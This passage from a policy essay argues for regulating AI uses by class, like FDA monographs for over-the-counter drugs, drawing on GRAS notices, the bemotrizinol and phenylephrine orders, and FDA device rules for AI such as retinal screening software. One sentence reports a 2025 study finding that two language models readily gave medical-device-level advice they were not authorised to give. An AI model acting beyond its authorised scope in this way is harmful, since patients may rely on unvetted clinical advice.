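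*FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* (Henderson, 2026) describes a rule, proposed on 10 August 2026, that would require companies to notify the FDA about most food substances they consider generally recognized as safe (GRAS) and explain why they consider them safe. Substances already on sale would need only a shorter form. The FDA would have up to 45 days to accept a notice for filing and then 180 days to respond, with two possible extensions of 90 days each. But a company could start selling before it sent the notice or while the FDA was still reviewing it. Companies would have 18 months to comply after a final rule took effect, so even a rule finished in early 2027 would not bind anyone until the second half of 2028.

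Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who now runs the Center for Science in the Public Interest, told Kim that the proposal has "no real enforcement mechanism". A company that stayed silent could still sell, and the FDA would only take the silence into account when choosing which substances to review. Patricia Zettler, a law professor and former FDA lawyer, pointed out that the agency can't go further on its own because Congress wrote the exemption into the statute.

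An AI law that let each company decide whether its own use was safe would repeat the food arrangement. Letting companies check their own uses against conditions someone else has written, as the EU also does for many AI systems, is much less risky. A duty to notify is far easier to include in the original statute than to add decades later, when companies are used to not having one.

### Registries, logs and spot tests for AI

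In AI, the company that turns a model into a product is most like a drug factory, while the developer of the underlying model is more like the supplier of an active ingredient. A company that builds a note-taker on a frontier model and relies on the developer's published test scores is doing roughly what Global Pharma did when it relied on its supplier's certificate. The conditions should require the company to test its own finished system, with the settings and types of patient it will be used for in practice, and to keep the results.

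The limits on combinations would carry over too. A software company could easily give a cleared note-taker a button that suggests a diagnosis. Even if a separate monograph covered diagnostic suggestions, somebody would need to check the two together, because an error in the note would feed into the suggestion.

A registry would be cheap. Each entry could name the company, the model and version, the deployment use, the setting and a person to contact. The registry would be most useful when somebody found a serious flaw in a model, because the regulator could look up every registered product built on that model the same day. The FDA can't easily do this for drugs. In its *Summary of FY 2026 Legislative Proposals*, the agency complains that annual reports from manufacturers don't show how heavily the companies rely on particular suppliers.

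AI also has an advantage over pills in that it can record what it does. A log of drafts, model versions and doctors' corrections would give the company continuous evidence about quality, and a sudden rise in corrections after an update would be a good early warning. The logs would contain confidential medical information, so the company would have to limit access to them and delete them after a while. They could also make the software look most accurate in clinics where doctors sign notes without reading them, because those doctors make no corrections.

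The drug rules for incident reports could apply to AI almost unchanged, including the broad definition of harm and the rule that a report is not an admission of fault. But people would probably report fewer of the problems, because they are harder to notice. While someone who gets a rash after taking a tablet can at least suspect the tablet, a patient whose allergy is missing from a clinic note may never find out, or may find out years later in a different hospital.

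That makes spot tests more important than they are for antacids. A regulator could buy an ordinary subscription, have actors play patients, and compare the notes with the recordings. Suppose the testers check 300 notes. If one note in 100 contains a serious error, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is only 26%. A test of this size would therefore expose bad products, but it wouldn't prove that the others are good. It would also be affordable, since the checking would take 100 hours at 20 minutes a note, and a fee as large as the FDA's facility fee would cover a clinician's time at about $190 an hour. The testers would have to stay anonymous so that the company couldn't give them a better version than its customers get. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to run cleanly during emissions tests.

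The FDA's advance notice requirement suits AI well, provided it applies to each company and not to every product. A firm entering a sensitive field for the first time would give notice, and the regulator would have a fixed period to review its testing and record-keeping. If the regulator did nothing, the firm could go ahead, and its later products for the same use would need only a registry entry. As with sterile drugs, experience with a low-risk product shouldn't count for a riskier one. A company that had sold office assistants for years would still give notice before selling its first medical tool. Six months seems long for software, and a month or two might be enough if inspectors could do most of the work remotely.

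### Who should do the checking?

Government inspectors have legal powers and no customers to please, but there are rarely enough of them. Bodie records that before the 2020 reforms, the FDA spent about 40 times as much on reviewing drugs under its prescription user-fee programme as on monograph drugs. An AI inspectorate would also have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete on quality and price, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that fell short. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took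 up a similar idea. Under the bill, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI systems. An early version also offered developers of certified systems a defence against lawsuits over injury and property damage.

Companies may choose the most lenient verifier. Credit rating agencies, which are paid by the firms whose debt they rate, gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Competition among verifiers increases this risk if the company being inspected is the one that pays. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to police the verifiers, but the government needs enough expertise to spot a bad one, and a shortage of expertise was a large part of the reason for using private firms.

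Some evidence suggests that better rules can help. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested changes to pollution auditing in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. Judging a clinic note is harder than measuring smoke, but all three changes would be easy to copy.

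Private verifiers would also have a smaller job under class clearance than in regulatory markets. Public experts would already have written the conditions and pass marks, so verifiers would only test products against them, as a laboratory might run the beaker test. Verifiers would then have less room to compete by being lenient. It might be sensible for licensed firms to do the routine testing, with fees going into a common fund, while government staff repeat a sample of the tests and investigate serious incidents.

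### What could replace the avoided application

Where no law bans an AI use by default, companies would need some other reason to pay for all this checking.

Developers would probably value protection from lawsuits more than any other reward. Drug law offers little support for it, since section 379r gives monograph products no such protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026), some states shield the makers of FDA-approved drugs from certain claims, unless the company withheld or misrepresented information that would have changed the FDA's decision. But the case for a shield is stronger when an agency has examined the actual product. Under class clearance, the agency has examined only the class, so a lawsuit may be the first time anyone outside the company looks closely at how a particular product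 was built.

Weaker protection seems more reasonable. Courts could presume that a conforming company took proper care, and let the injured person show otherwise. The company would lose the presumption if it had hidden test results or failed to report incidents. Congress would need to write that exception into the AI statute itself. The Congressional Research Service reports that appeals courts disagree about the exceptions in the state drug laws. At least two have blocked claims that depend on proving that a company deceived the FDA, because policing such fraud is the FDA's job. Another has let similar claims proceed.

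Protection from state laws has a much better precedent in section 379r, and it would appeal to companies that face different AI rules in different states. It is also politically difficult, as the US Senate showed in July 2025 when it voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A narrower bargain, modeled on the drug statute, would remove states' power over a particular use only once a federal monograph for it was in force. To work as a reward, the protection would have to cover only conforming products, so a state could still regulate a note-taker whose maker had ignored the monograph. States could keep the right to apply for exemptions, and injured people could keep the right to sue.

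Public contracts are the easiest reward to arrange, because a government can decide to buy only conforming systems without banning anything or overriding any state's laws. This could matter a good deal for medical note-taking, because public hospitals and the Department of Veterans Affairs are large customers, and private hospitals might copy their purchasing rules rather than write their own. It would matter much less for a homework tutor or a companion app sold directly to families, because the maker may never bid for a government contract.

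## How a monograph is added to, changed or withdrawn

The FDA finished its antacid monograph in a little over two years. But it still hadn't finished many other monographs by March 2020, when Congress replaced the old procedure, 48 years after the OTC Drug Review began. An AI regulator would probably have to revise its conditions much more often than the FDA revises those for antacids, so such delays would be an even bigger problem.

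### Why the review stalled

Part of the trouble was the Review's size. In *Modernizing FDA's Regulation of Over-the-Counter Drugs*, her testimony to Congress as head of the FDA's drug centre, Woodcock (2017) counted about 88 rulemakings under way. About a third of the monographs were not final. The Review had also grown, as the FDA was given more products to judge. Companies had begun selling prescription ingredients over the counter on the strength of panel reports, and in 1976 the FDA issued a rule that let them do so if a proposed monograph put the ingredient in Category I. The companies took the risk that the final monograph would leave the ingredient out.

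Repeated rounds of publication and comment also made the procedure slow. Guo and colleagues explain that the FDA designed it when courts had not yet settled whether the agency's regulations bound companies or merely stated its opinion. The FDA offered hearings and extra rounds of comment so that judges would treat monographs as binding law. The courts soon ruled in the FDA's favour, but the agency kept the extra steps. Congress and several presidents then added requirements for federal rules in general, such as estimates of paperwork, effects on small businesses, and costs and benefits. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Regulation of Over-the-Counter Drug Products Should Be Streamlined* points out that the FDA decides on a new drug application alone, whereas the health department and often the White House budget office also reviewed changes to a monograph.

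Woodcock's example was the monograph for external analgesics, which are creams and similar products for pain and itching. Between December 1979 and November 1997 the FDA published 22 notices about it. In some it corrected earlier notices or extended the comment period, and in others it reopened the file for new data or added uses such as poison ivy and cold sores. By 2017 it had issued final rules for a few uses, but not for the monograph as a whole. New evidence kept arriving while a rule was pending, and the FDA often had to restart the process to consider it.

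The agency also had very little money for the work. In fiscal year 2016 it spent $320.9 million of its congressional funding on reviewing drugs in the prescription user-fee programme and $7.9 million on monograph drugs, a ratio of about 40 to 1. Adding the $836.9 million that companies paid in prescription fees, which the FDA could not legally spend on monographs, raises the ratio to nearly 150 to 1. New prescription drugs need more work per product, but the FDA had fewer than 30 full-time staff to oversee some 300,000 OTC products.

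Some people close to the Review didn't think money was the main problem. At a public hearing in 2014, Peter Barton Hutt, who had briefed the panels as the FDA's chief counsel forty years earlier, said the agency had "all the money in the world" but had never given the right people the authority to finish. Another lawyer, Gary Yingling, blamed senior managers for not making the Review a priority. Both explanations are plausible, because an agency with few staff and no deadline tends to work on whatever a court or Congress orders next. Woodcock reported that a sunscreen law, a court-supervised timetable for antiseptics and urgent safety problems took up essentially all the FDA's capacity for reviewing monographs from 2015 to 2017.

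The antiseptic timetable came from a lawsuit. The FDA first proposed a monograph for antimicrobial products in 1974. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued over the delay in 2010, and the FDA agreed to a schedule in 2013. In September 2016, 42 years after the first proposal, it excluded triclosan and 18 other ingredients from consumer hand washes. By contrast, lawsuits had slowed the Review in its early years, when companies were challenging the FDA's authority.

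The delays affected safety warnings too. In 2013 the FDA learned that acetaminophen (paracetamol) could cause serious skin reactions. It quickly had a warning added to prescription products, but requiring one on monograph products would have taken a new rule, so it published guidance asking manufacturers to add the warning themselves. Pew describes a worse case from 2007, when an FDA advisory committee recommended against giving cough and cold medicines to children under six. An internal FDA review had linked decongestants and antihistamines to deaths in that age group. The FDA did not change the monograph, which permitted use from the age of two. Companies voluntarily changed their labels, but only to advise against use under four.

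### On sale while awaiting a verdict

The FDA could not take hundreds of thousands of products off the shelves while it reviewed them, so in 1972 it announced a moratorium on action against OTC drugs under review, except in cases of fraud or serious danger to health. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion, meaning that an agency chooses not to act against a possible violation. Most drugs still awaiting a decision stayed on sale because of it.

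The FDA's regulations originally let companies keep selling Category III drugs, those with too little evidence, even after the final monograph, as long as they were running tests. Consumers sued, and in *Cutler v. Kennedy* (1979) a federal district court in Washington held that the regulations were unlawful to the extent that they "affirmatively sanction" such sales. The statute required evidence that a drug worked, and the FDA had no power to license a drug without it.

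The FDA dropped the regulation and, from 1981, required companies to supply missing evidence within twelve months of the tentative monograph, before the final one instead of after it. The agency maintained that it wasn't authorising anything in the meantime, only deciding where to spend its resources. In a guide for its enforcement staff, it said that until a monograph was final it would generally act only against potential health hazards. Since a final monograph could be decades away, shoppers would have noticed little difference. Guo and colleagues report that companies relied on this guide and a companion to it for the next forty years.

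Consumers sued again over the new arrangement. In *Cutler v. Hayes* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the twelve-month period and the policy of not enforcing. It held that an agency with limited resources could reasonably give unnecessary expense for consumers a lower priority than threats to human life. The judges also thought it would be futile, and ruinous for manufacturers, to remove a drug that later evidence might show to be effective. They called the Review sluggish but did not decide whether the delay was unlawful. They told the lower court to examine the FDA's reasons for the delay and weigh its benefits against its consequences. The FDA then thought it might finish by 1990, while the plaintiffs had evidence suggesting it would take until nearly 2000.

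Together the two rulings meant that the FDA could tolerate an unproven drug but could not officially permit it. This left companies in a weak legal position, because the agency could change its policy at any time, even without public notice. They also had little reason to do research. A company selling a Category III drug was already earning money, and a proper trial could only confirm the label's claims or end the product's sale. The FDA acknowledged in 2014 that the arrangement discouraged studies.

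A panel on AI note-taking would face the same problem from the start, since hospitals already use these tools. But *Cutler v. Kennedy* rested on the wording of the drug statute, and Congress could write a different statute for AI. It could, for example, let companies continue with a Category III use for two years if they registered their products and reported errors. The permission would then lapse unless the regulator had found the evidence good enough. The time limit would be essential, because without it companies would have every reason to stay in Category III as long as they could.

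### Orders instead of rules

Congress changed the procedure in the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of 27 March 2020. The FDA now posts a proposed administrative order on its website, takes comments, and issues a final order. This requires one round of comment instead of at least two. Because an order is not a regulation, the agency also avoids many of the requirements that Congress and presidents had added to rulemaking.

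Congress also dealt with the backlog, largely by turning existing monographs, including many that had only reached the tentative stage, into final orders by law. That settled the legal status of many products without a new review of the evidence. However, Bodie lists the continued sale of drugs with no final verdict among the issues that the Act may not have fully resolved.

Either the FDA or a "requestor" can start the process. A requestor must be someone who makes, sells, processes or is developing a monograph drug, so a patients' group can comment on an order but can't file a request for one. This rule seems too narrow for AI. Hospitals and doctors would often be the first to notice that a condition was out of date, and a developer has little reason to ask for a stricter one.

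The FDA can issue an interim order before taking comments when a drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, or when a label change could reasonably be expected to reduce a significant or unreasonable risk of a serious side effect. An AI regulator would need this power at least as much, because one faulty update could reach every clinic using a product on the same day. Congress also allowed some minor changes to a drug's dosage form without a new order, but the FDA took five years to propose the first conditions for these, which it did in June 2025 for tablets and similar products. An AI version of the system would have to define routine software updates much faster than that.

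A company that gets a new ingredient or use into a monograph can now receive 18 months of exclusivity, during which only it and its licensees may sell the new version. The earlier routes offered no exclusivity, so competitors could use a company's expensive trials to enter the market, and few companies tried. The same problem would arise with AI, where a trial good enough to clear a use would clear it for everyone. But 18 months is longer than many AI models stay current, and giving one firm sole rights to a use for that long would defeat much of the purpose of class clearance. Cost-sharing looks better. Under US pesticide law, later applicants who rely on another company's data generally have to offer to pay for it, and an AI law could require the same of companies that register under a new monograph.

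User fees were the other large change. Companies pay to file a request, in addition to the yearly charge on factories. FDA's *Over-the-Counter Monograph Drug User Fee Amendments* (2025), a fee notice, set the fiscal year 2026 price at $587,529 for major requests, including those for new ingredients, and $117,505 for a list of smaller ones. Requests to strengthen certain safety information on a label are free. Monograph work cost the agency $68.2 million in fiscal year 2024, more than eight times the 2016 figure, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same activities. Congress first authorised the fees for 2021 to 2025, and in November 2025 it extended them to the end of fiscal year 2030.

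The money took years to have much effect. Woodcock had warned that a new reviewer needs about two years of training. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, outside mandates, safety work and setting up the new system took up essentially all of the agency's review capacity for the first three years. FDA received its first order request in fiscal year 2024 and none that counted towards its review goals in 2025. One request in five years is very few for a market this large. Companies may be content with their current ingredients, or may find the trials and fees too expensive even with 18 months of exclusivity.

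### Bemotrizinol gets in

That first request concerned bemotrizinol, a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans have used for decades. Most countries regulate sunscreens as cosmetics, but American law treats them as drugs because they are meant to prevent sunburn. For about thirty years, the FDA counted only American sales when deciding whether people had used an ingredient widely enough or long enough to qualify for a monograph. A company with an ingredient sold only abroad therefore needed a new drug application.

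In 2002 the FDA opened another route, the time and extent application. A company could rely on foreign sales if consumers in one country had been able to buy the product without a prescription for at least five continuous years. The agency expected about fifty applications and thirty new products a year. By March 2020 it had admitted no ingredients this way. The applications still led into the old rulemaking process, and the FDA wanted much the same trials as for a new drug application.

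A manufacturer applied for bemotrizinol by this route in 2005. It was one of eight sunscreen ingredients still waiting when Congress passed the Sunscreen Innovation Act in 2014, which allowed the FDA to decide on them by order. In early 2015 the agency tentatively concluded that it didn't have enough data to accept bemotrizinol. The law firm Venable's *FDA Clears the Way for Bemotrizinol* attributes the Act's failure to procedural burdens and disputes over data. Guo and colleagues add that Congress had provided no fees or significant new money.

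DSM Nutritional Products filed the new request to add bemotrizinol to the sunscreen monograph on 23 September 2024. The FDA issued a proposed order on 12 December 2025, took comments until 26 January 2026, and issued the final order on 10 June 2026. The whole process took 625 days, or more than 20 months. Venable's figure of roughly 15 months covers only the time to the proposed order. The FDA's usual goal for a major request is 17.5 months, so it seems to have finished about three months late. The FDA announced that bemotrizinol was the first new active ingredient in the sunscreen monograph since the late 1990s, and the first it had added to any monograph under the 2020 procedure.

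FDA's *Final Administrative Order (OTC000039)* (2026) allows bemotrizinol in sunscreens at up to 6% for adults and for children from six months old. The agency relied on two independent trials of effectiveness in people and on evidence that very little bemotrizinol passes through the skin. It excluded mixtures with two older sunscreen ingredients that it considers unsafe, and aerosol cans in which the propellant mixes with the sunscreen. DSM had submitted a ten-week stability study to support the aerosols, but the study didn't include measurements from when the cans were first filled. The amount of bemotrizinol after ten weeks was close to the lower limit, and the FDA couldn't tell whether it had broken down or had been low from the start. An AI panel could be similarly selective, for example by accepting AI note-taking for routine appointments but not for emergency departments until someone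 had tested it there.

This was about as easy a case as the FDA could expect. The ingredient had a long record abroad, a company was paying for the review, and nearly all of the roughly 50 comments were in favour. The order took effect on 9 August 2026, and DSM's exclusivity runs until February 2028. Other manufacturers will by then have waited more than 22 years from the 2005 application.

### Phenylephrine stays

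The FDA has found it harder to remove an ingredient. Phenylephrine is a decongestant in many oral cold medicines, including DayQuil. Bishop, an FDA reviewer, traces its status to the 1976 monograph proposal, which included nasal decongestants, in the presentation *Background and Regulatory History of Oral Phenylephrine*. In 1985, the FDA proposed to accept phenylephrine as safe and effective. It did so in the final monograph of 1994 and added a second form of the drug in 2006.

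Much of the original evidence for phenylephrine came from small studies that measured how easily air passed through the nose. Like the antacid panel's beaker of acid, this was a stand-in for the relief customers wanted. Whether phenylephrine worked became more important from 2006, when a new federal law moved pseudoephedrine, a rival decongestant, behind the pharmacy counter and manufacturers switched many products to phenylephrine. Researchers at the University of Florida petitioned the FDA in 2007 to reconsider the dose, and an advisory committee that year wanted better trials.

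The better trials did not show that phenylephrine relieves congestion. In one, published in 2015, Eli Meltzer and colleagues gave 539 adults with hay fever either a placebo or phenylephrine at one of four doses, from the standard 10 milligrams up to 40. None of the doses relieved congestion significantly better than the placebo. Newer laboratory methods suggest this may be because less than 1% of a swallowed dose seems to reach the bloodstream in active form. Researchers had earlier put the figure at 38%.

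In September 2023 the FDA's advisory committee on non-prescription drugs voted 16 to 0 that the evidence did not show the standard oral dose of phenylephrine to be effective. In November 2024 the agency issued *Proposed Administrative Order OTC000036*, which would remove both oral forms from the monograph because they are not effective, rather than because of safety concerns. In its consumer page, *Key Information about Nonprescription, Over-the-Counter (OTC), Oral Phenylephrine*, the agency reports very few serious side effects when people follow the label and says companies may keep selling the drug until it issues a final order.

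The public had until 7 May 2025 to comment. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Proposal to Remove Oral Phenylephrine from the OTC Monograph*, the removal would take effect a year after the final order. In July 2026, Richman (2026) complained in *Should DayQuil be legal?* that the FDA was nearly three years into a "glacial" process. The FDA appears not to have issued a final order by early December 2026. If it issued one now, companies could keep selling oral phenylephrine until late 2027, four years after the vote.

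The FDA took 180 days to go from proposal to final order for bemotrizinol, but more than two years after proposing to remove phenylephrine, it still hasn't issued a final order. HBW Insight's *US Proposal To Remove Phenylephrine From OTC Monograph Could Stress-Test Streamlined Process* had predicted that this would probably be the first proposed order to meet opposition. Americans spent about $1.8 billion on products containing the drug in 2022, so the sellers have a lot to lose, while no company would gain 18 months of exclusivity from a removal. The FDA can't use its fast procedure either, because that is for dangerous drugs and phenylephrine is only ineffective. An AI tool that made up allergies would probably meet a similar test for urgent action, but one that failed to save doctors any time might stay on the cleared list for years.

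Phenylephrine is the same molecule that the panel reviewed in the 1970s, but the verdict on it has changed because the evidence has. An AI regulator would have to cope with changes in the product as well as in the evidence. One precaution would be to have each AI monograph expire, perhaps three years after it took effect, unless fresh evidence supported renewal. Companies that wanted to keep the clearance would then have a reason to pay for new trials, and would no longer benefit from delay. The law could extend the clearance for a limited time if companies had submitted their new evidence before the deadline, so that a slow regulator didn't shut down good products by accident.

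## How the FDA already clears some medical AI by class

American medical device law comes closest to a monograph system for AI. Software sold to diagnose or treat disease generally counts as a device, and a company can't sell a new kind of device without the FDA's permission. New kinds of medical AI are therefore banned by default, unlike most uses of AI, and the FDA has been deciding for years how far to relax that ban.

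### Risk classes and new device types

Congress set up the system in 1976. It sorts devices by risk into three classes, which are unrelated to the drug panels' Categories I, II and III. Class I covers simple devices such as elastic bandages, whose makers only have to follow general rules on registration, labelling and manufacturing. Class II covers moderate-risk devices and adds special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device, such as particular tests or warnings. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, normally need premarket approval, the device counterpart of a new drug application.

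A device unlike anything on the market starts in class III, regardless of its risk. If the risk is low to moderate, the company can request a De Novo classification instead, according to DataGuidance's outline of the routes to market. When the FDA agrees, it allows the product onto the market and creates a new device type, usually in class II, with its own special controls. The next company with a similar product files a premarket notification, or 510(k), showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new product less safe or effective, or raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

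A De Novo decision uses the evidence about one product to set conditions for a whole type, which is roughly what the drug panels did for ingredients. But FDA staff still examine each later product before its maker may sell it, so a 510(k) is still individual review, though a lighter kind. In fiscal year 2026, the standard fee was $173,782 for a De Novo request and $26,067 for a 510(k).

The system works like a monograph only when the FDA also exempts a device type from the 510(k). The company then checks its product against the controls, registers, lists the product and starts selling, much as the antacid maker does. The FDA has exempted most class I types and a smaller number in class II, including powered hospital beds.

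### One type of AI, from trial to regulation

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and many patients never get the yearly eye examination that would catch it. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that lets an ordinary clinic do the screening, through a De Novo request. Staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another screening in a year, without a doctor having to interpret the pictures.

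Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the software, and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Among the 819 whose results they could analyse, it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease, against a target of 85%, and correctly gave a negative result for 91% of those without, against a target of 82.5%. It therefore missed about one in eight patients with more than mild disease, which the FDA judged acceptable for people who might otherwise not have been examined.

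The FDA then created a type called "retinal diagnostic software device" and wrote special controls for it. A company must test its software clinically under the expected conditions of use, report, with confidence intervals, how often it is right and wrong, and measure how much results vary with the camera and the person operating it. It must supply a training programme for the staff who take the pictures and show that it works. It must set out which technical changes are large enough to affect safety, and print the trial results in the labelling.

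These are sensible conditions, and a panel writing an AI monograph could copy most of them, but they don't set a minimum score. The antacid monograph requires the beaker to reach pH 3.5, while the retinal regulation requires a company to measure accuracy and leaves the FDA to decide whether the figure is high enough. Other AI types have the same gap. The special controls for software that predicts a baby's delivery date, which Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI* reproduces, require performance goals that are "clinically justified", but the company proposes those goals, so someone at the FDA has to look at each product. To exempt such a type safely, the agency would first have to set a numerical threshold to replace the reviewer's judgment.

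The FDA then cleared Eyenuk's EyeArt through the 510(k) pathway in 2020 and AEYE Health's AEYE-DS in 2022. Because the device type already existed, neither company had to file a De Novo request, and both knew what sort of study to run. But each still had to produce clinical evidence for its own software and could not rely on the IDx-DR trial the way an antacid maker relies on the panel's report.

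Another weakness of comparison with a predicate is that small differences can add up over a long chain, because each product needs to match only an earlier one. Researchers who traced the ancestry of a metal hip implant, which its maker recalled after it failed in many patients, found 95 earlier devices going back more than five decades. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process could not be turned into a real test of safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it. The problem also affects AI devices. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues reported in 2023 that more than a third of the cleared AI devices they studied descended from a predicate that did not use AI. A monograph avoids this drift because every product has to meet the same written standard.

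### Attempts to drop the review

Since 1998 the FDA has used a short list of criteria for exempting class II device types. It asks whether the type has a significant history of false claims or inherent risks, and whether experts know which characteristics make it safe and effective. Any change for the worse must also be either easy for users to notice before it does harm or unlikely to cause injury or a wrong diagnosis. A nurse can see that a hospital bed rail is broken, but a radiologist who has come to rely on software can't see that it has become slightly worse at finding small bleeds, because it reports "nothing found" both when it misses a bleed and when there is none.

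The health department largely ignored these criteria in the last days of the first Trump administration. In a Federal Register notice of 15 January 2021, it proposed to exempt 84 device types from the 510(k), including several kinds of software for analysing medical images. Its main evidence was that the FDA's database held few or no reports of harm from these devices. In April 2021, under a new administration, the department and the FDA withdrew the proposal, saying that a low count of reports could not by itself justify an exemption. That seems right, especially for AI, because patients and doctors often fail to notice its mistakes.

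In 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company whose software reads scans, petitioned for something narrower. It wanted exemptions for several types of radiology software, but only for companies that already had clearance for a product of the same type. Home genetic tests for health risks provide a precedent. Since 2018 a company has needed FDA review of its first such test, and has then been able to add most others without a new notification, though not certain riskier ones such as tests for inherited cancer risk. By law, the FDA can grant a petition like Harrison.ai's only if it finds that notification isn't necessary to assure safety and effectiveness, and it must first take public comments for 60 days.

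Under the one-review model, a company's first clearance is weaker evidence about its later products in AI than in genetic testing. A genetics laboratory that can read one stretch of DNA accurately can probably read another with the same equipment. A company whose software is good at spotting collapsed lungs has shown that it can run a study and keep records, but not that its next product can spot a brain haemorrhage. The model would suit AI better if it removed the wait but still required each new product to pass a test, for example on a hidden set of scans held by an independent laboratory.

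The FDA had already tried vetting firms in its Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, announced in 2017. It chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and Fitbit. The agency planned to assess each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and how actively it looked for problems early. A company that did well would be able to release low-risk software without review and get a faster review of its other software, in exchange for sharing data on how its products performed.

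In its final report, published in September 2022, the FDA said that it had been unable to carry out the full approach under existing law and that a new system would need legislation. It could only test the scheme alongside its ordinary reviews, on a small number of products, and critics in the Senate had questioned whether it had the legal power to do even that. Firms also change, as products do. Google bought Fitbit in 2021, while the pilot was running, and another participant, Pear Therapeutics, went bankrupt in 2023. An AI monograph could reasonably add a requirement that the company be vetted, much as drug law requires a registered factory, but this would be a poor substitute for the monograph's other conditions.

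### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has had more success with clearing future versions of one product. A predetermined change control plan describes the changes a company expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product. If a later change fits the plan and passes its tests, the company can release the new version without another application. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020. Congress did not authorise them until December 2022.

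The maker of a retinal screening product might use a plan to add a new camera model, or to retrain the software on more photographs and release it if it did at least as well on a fixed test set. It couldn't use the plan to start detecting glaucoma, because that would be a new intended use. Under the normal rules, a change that the plan doesn't describe needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Congress also limited how far products can drift from one generation to the next. If a competitor uses the product as a predicate, the FDA may compare the competitor's product only with the version it originally reviewed, not one since altered under the plan.

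A plan of this kind covers one product from one company, but an AI monograph could include a plan for the whole product type, listing the updates that any company may make after repeating specified tests. This would handle routine software changes much better than a new order for each one.

Generative AI fits this method less well because so many parts of a product can change at once. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists the underlying model, prompts, document retrieval, guardrails and interface as parts that can change. A company can't describe a model that its supplier hasn't built yet, but it could describe the tests any new model would have to pass, and those tests may be the more useful part of a plan.

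### Software the FDA leaves alone

Much health software falls outside this system. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds from the definition of a device, including software for administrative work and for encouraging a healthy lifestyle. The FDA also declines to regulate low-risk wellness products, such as apps that track sleep or help with stress, as long as they make no claims about disease. In January 2026 it extended this policy to some wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure without piercing the skin, if the company sells them only for wellness.

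Software that advises doctors is exempt from the device rules if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a professional's decision, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its advice. Under guidance from 2022, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA relaxed this in January 2026 and now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

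These exemptions clear whole classes of AI with no register and almost no conditions. They also depend on what a company says its product is for, but a general-purpose model's output isn't limited to that purpose. Gary Weissman and colleagues found in 2025 that two popular language models readily produced the kind of advice that would make a product a medical device, though neither was authorised for that use.

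AI note-taking probably falls outside the device rules too. Hall Render lists clinical documentation among the uses that may be beyond the FDA's jurisdiction. The agency's closest equivalent to a monograph for AI may therefore not cover one of the most common uses of AI in medicine, unless the software also suggests a diagnosis or treatment.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

The special controls and change plans were developed for software that does one thing, such as grading a photograph. Generative AI can answer almost any question, and the FDA has almost no experience clearing it. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no device on the market used it in a regulated way. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consulting firm that helps companies obtain clearance, identifies one exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025.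 But UpDoc uses a language model only for the conversation, and its decisions follow a fixed protocol, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

The FDA's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions, on 18 August 2026. The paper isn't guidance, even in draft, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it discusses. Covington points out that the agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 but didn't issue its main guidance until years later.

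The paper starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does, which ranges from giving information, such as a heart disease risk score, to directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. According to Innolitics, the FDA rates advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash as low risk, and advice to a patient with chest pain on whether to go to hospital as high risk. Among software that acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

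The FDA would judge the software by the substance of what it tells users, so an instruction would still count as an instruction even with "talk to your doctor" added. Software for patients may count as riskier than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. A conversation can begin with general information and end with a treatment plan, so the agency would look at where realistic conversations lead.

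The grid would be useful for deciding which uses suit class clearance. Monographs could cover uses near the low corner, while uses near the high corner could need individual review. The paper doesn't propose this. Covington observes that the paper doesn't show how the grid relates to classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each region would require. The law firm WSGR adds that the grid isn't meant to determine whether a product is a device.

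### Testing software as if it were a doctor

Nobody can test every question that an open-ended AI system might receive. The FDA's proposed solution borrows from how medicine assesses candidates, who are tested on core skills and then observed at work. The evaluation would cover the finished product, including its prompts, safeguards and interface, not just the model.

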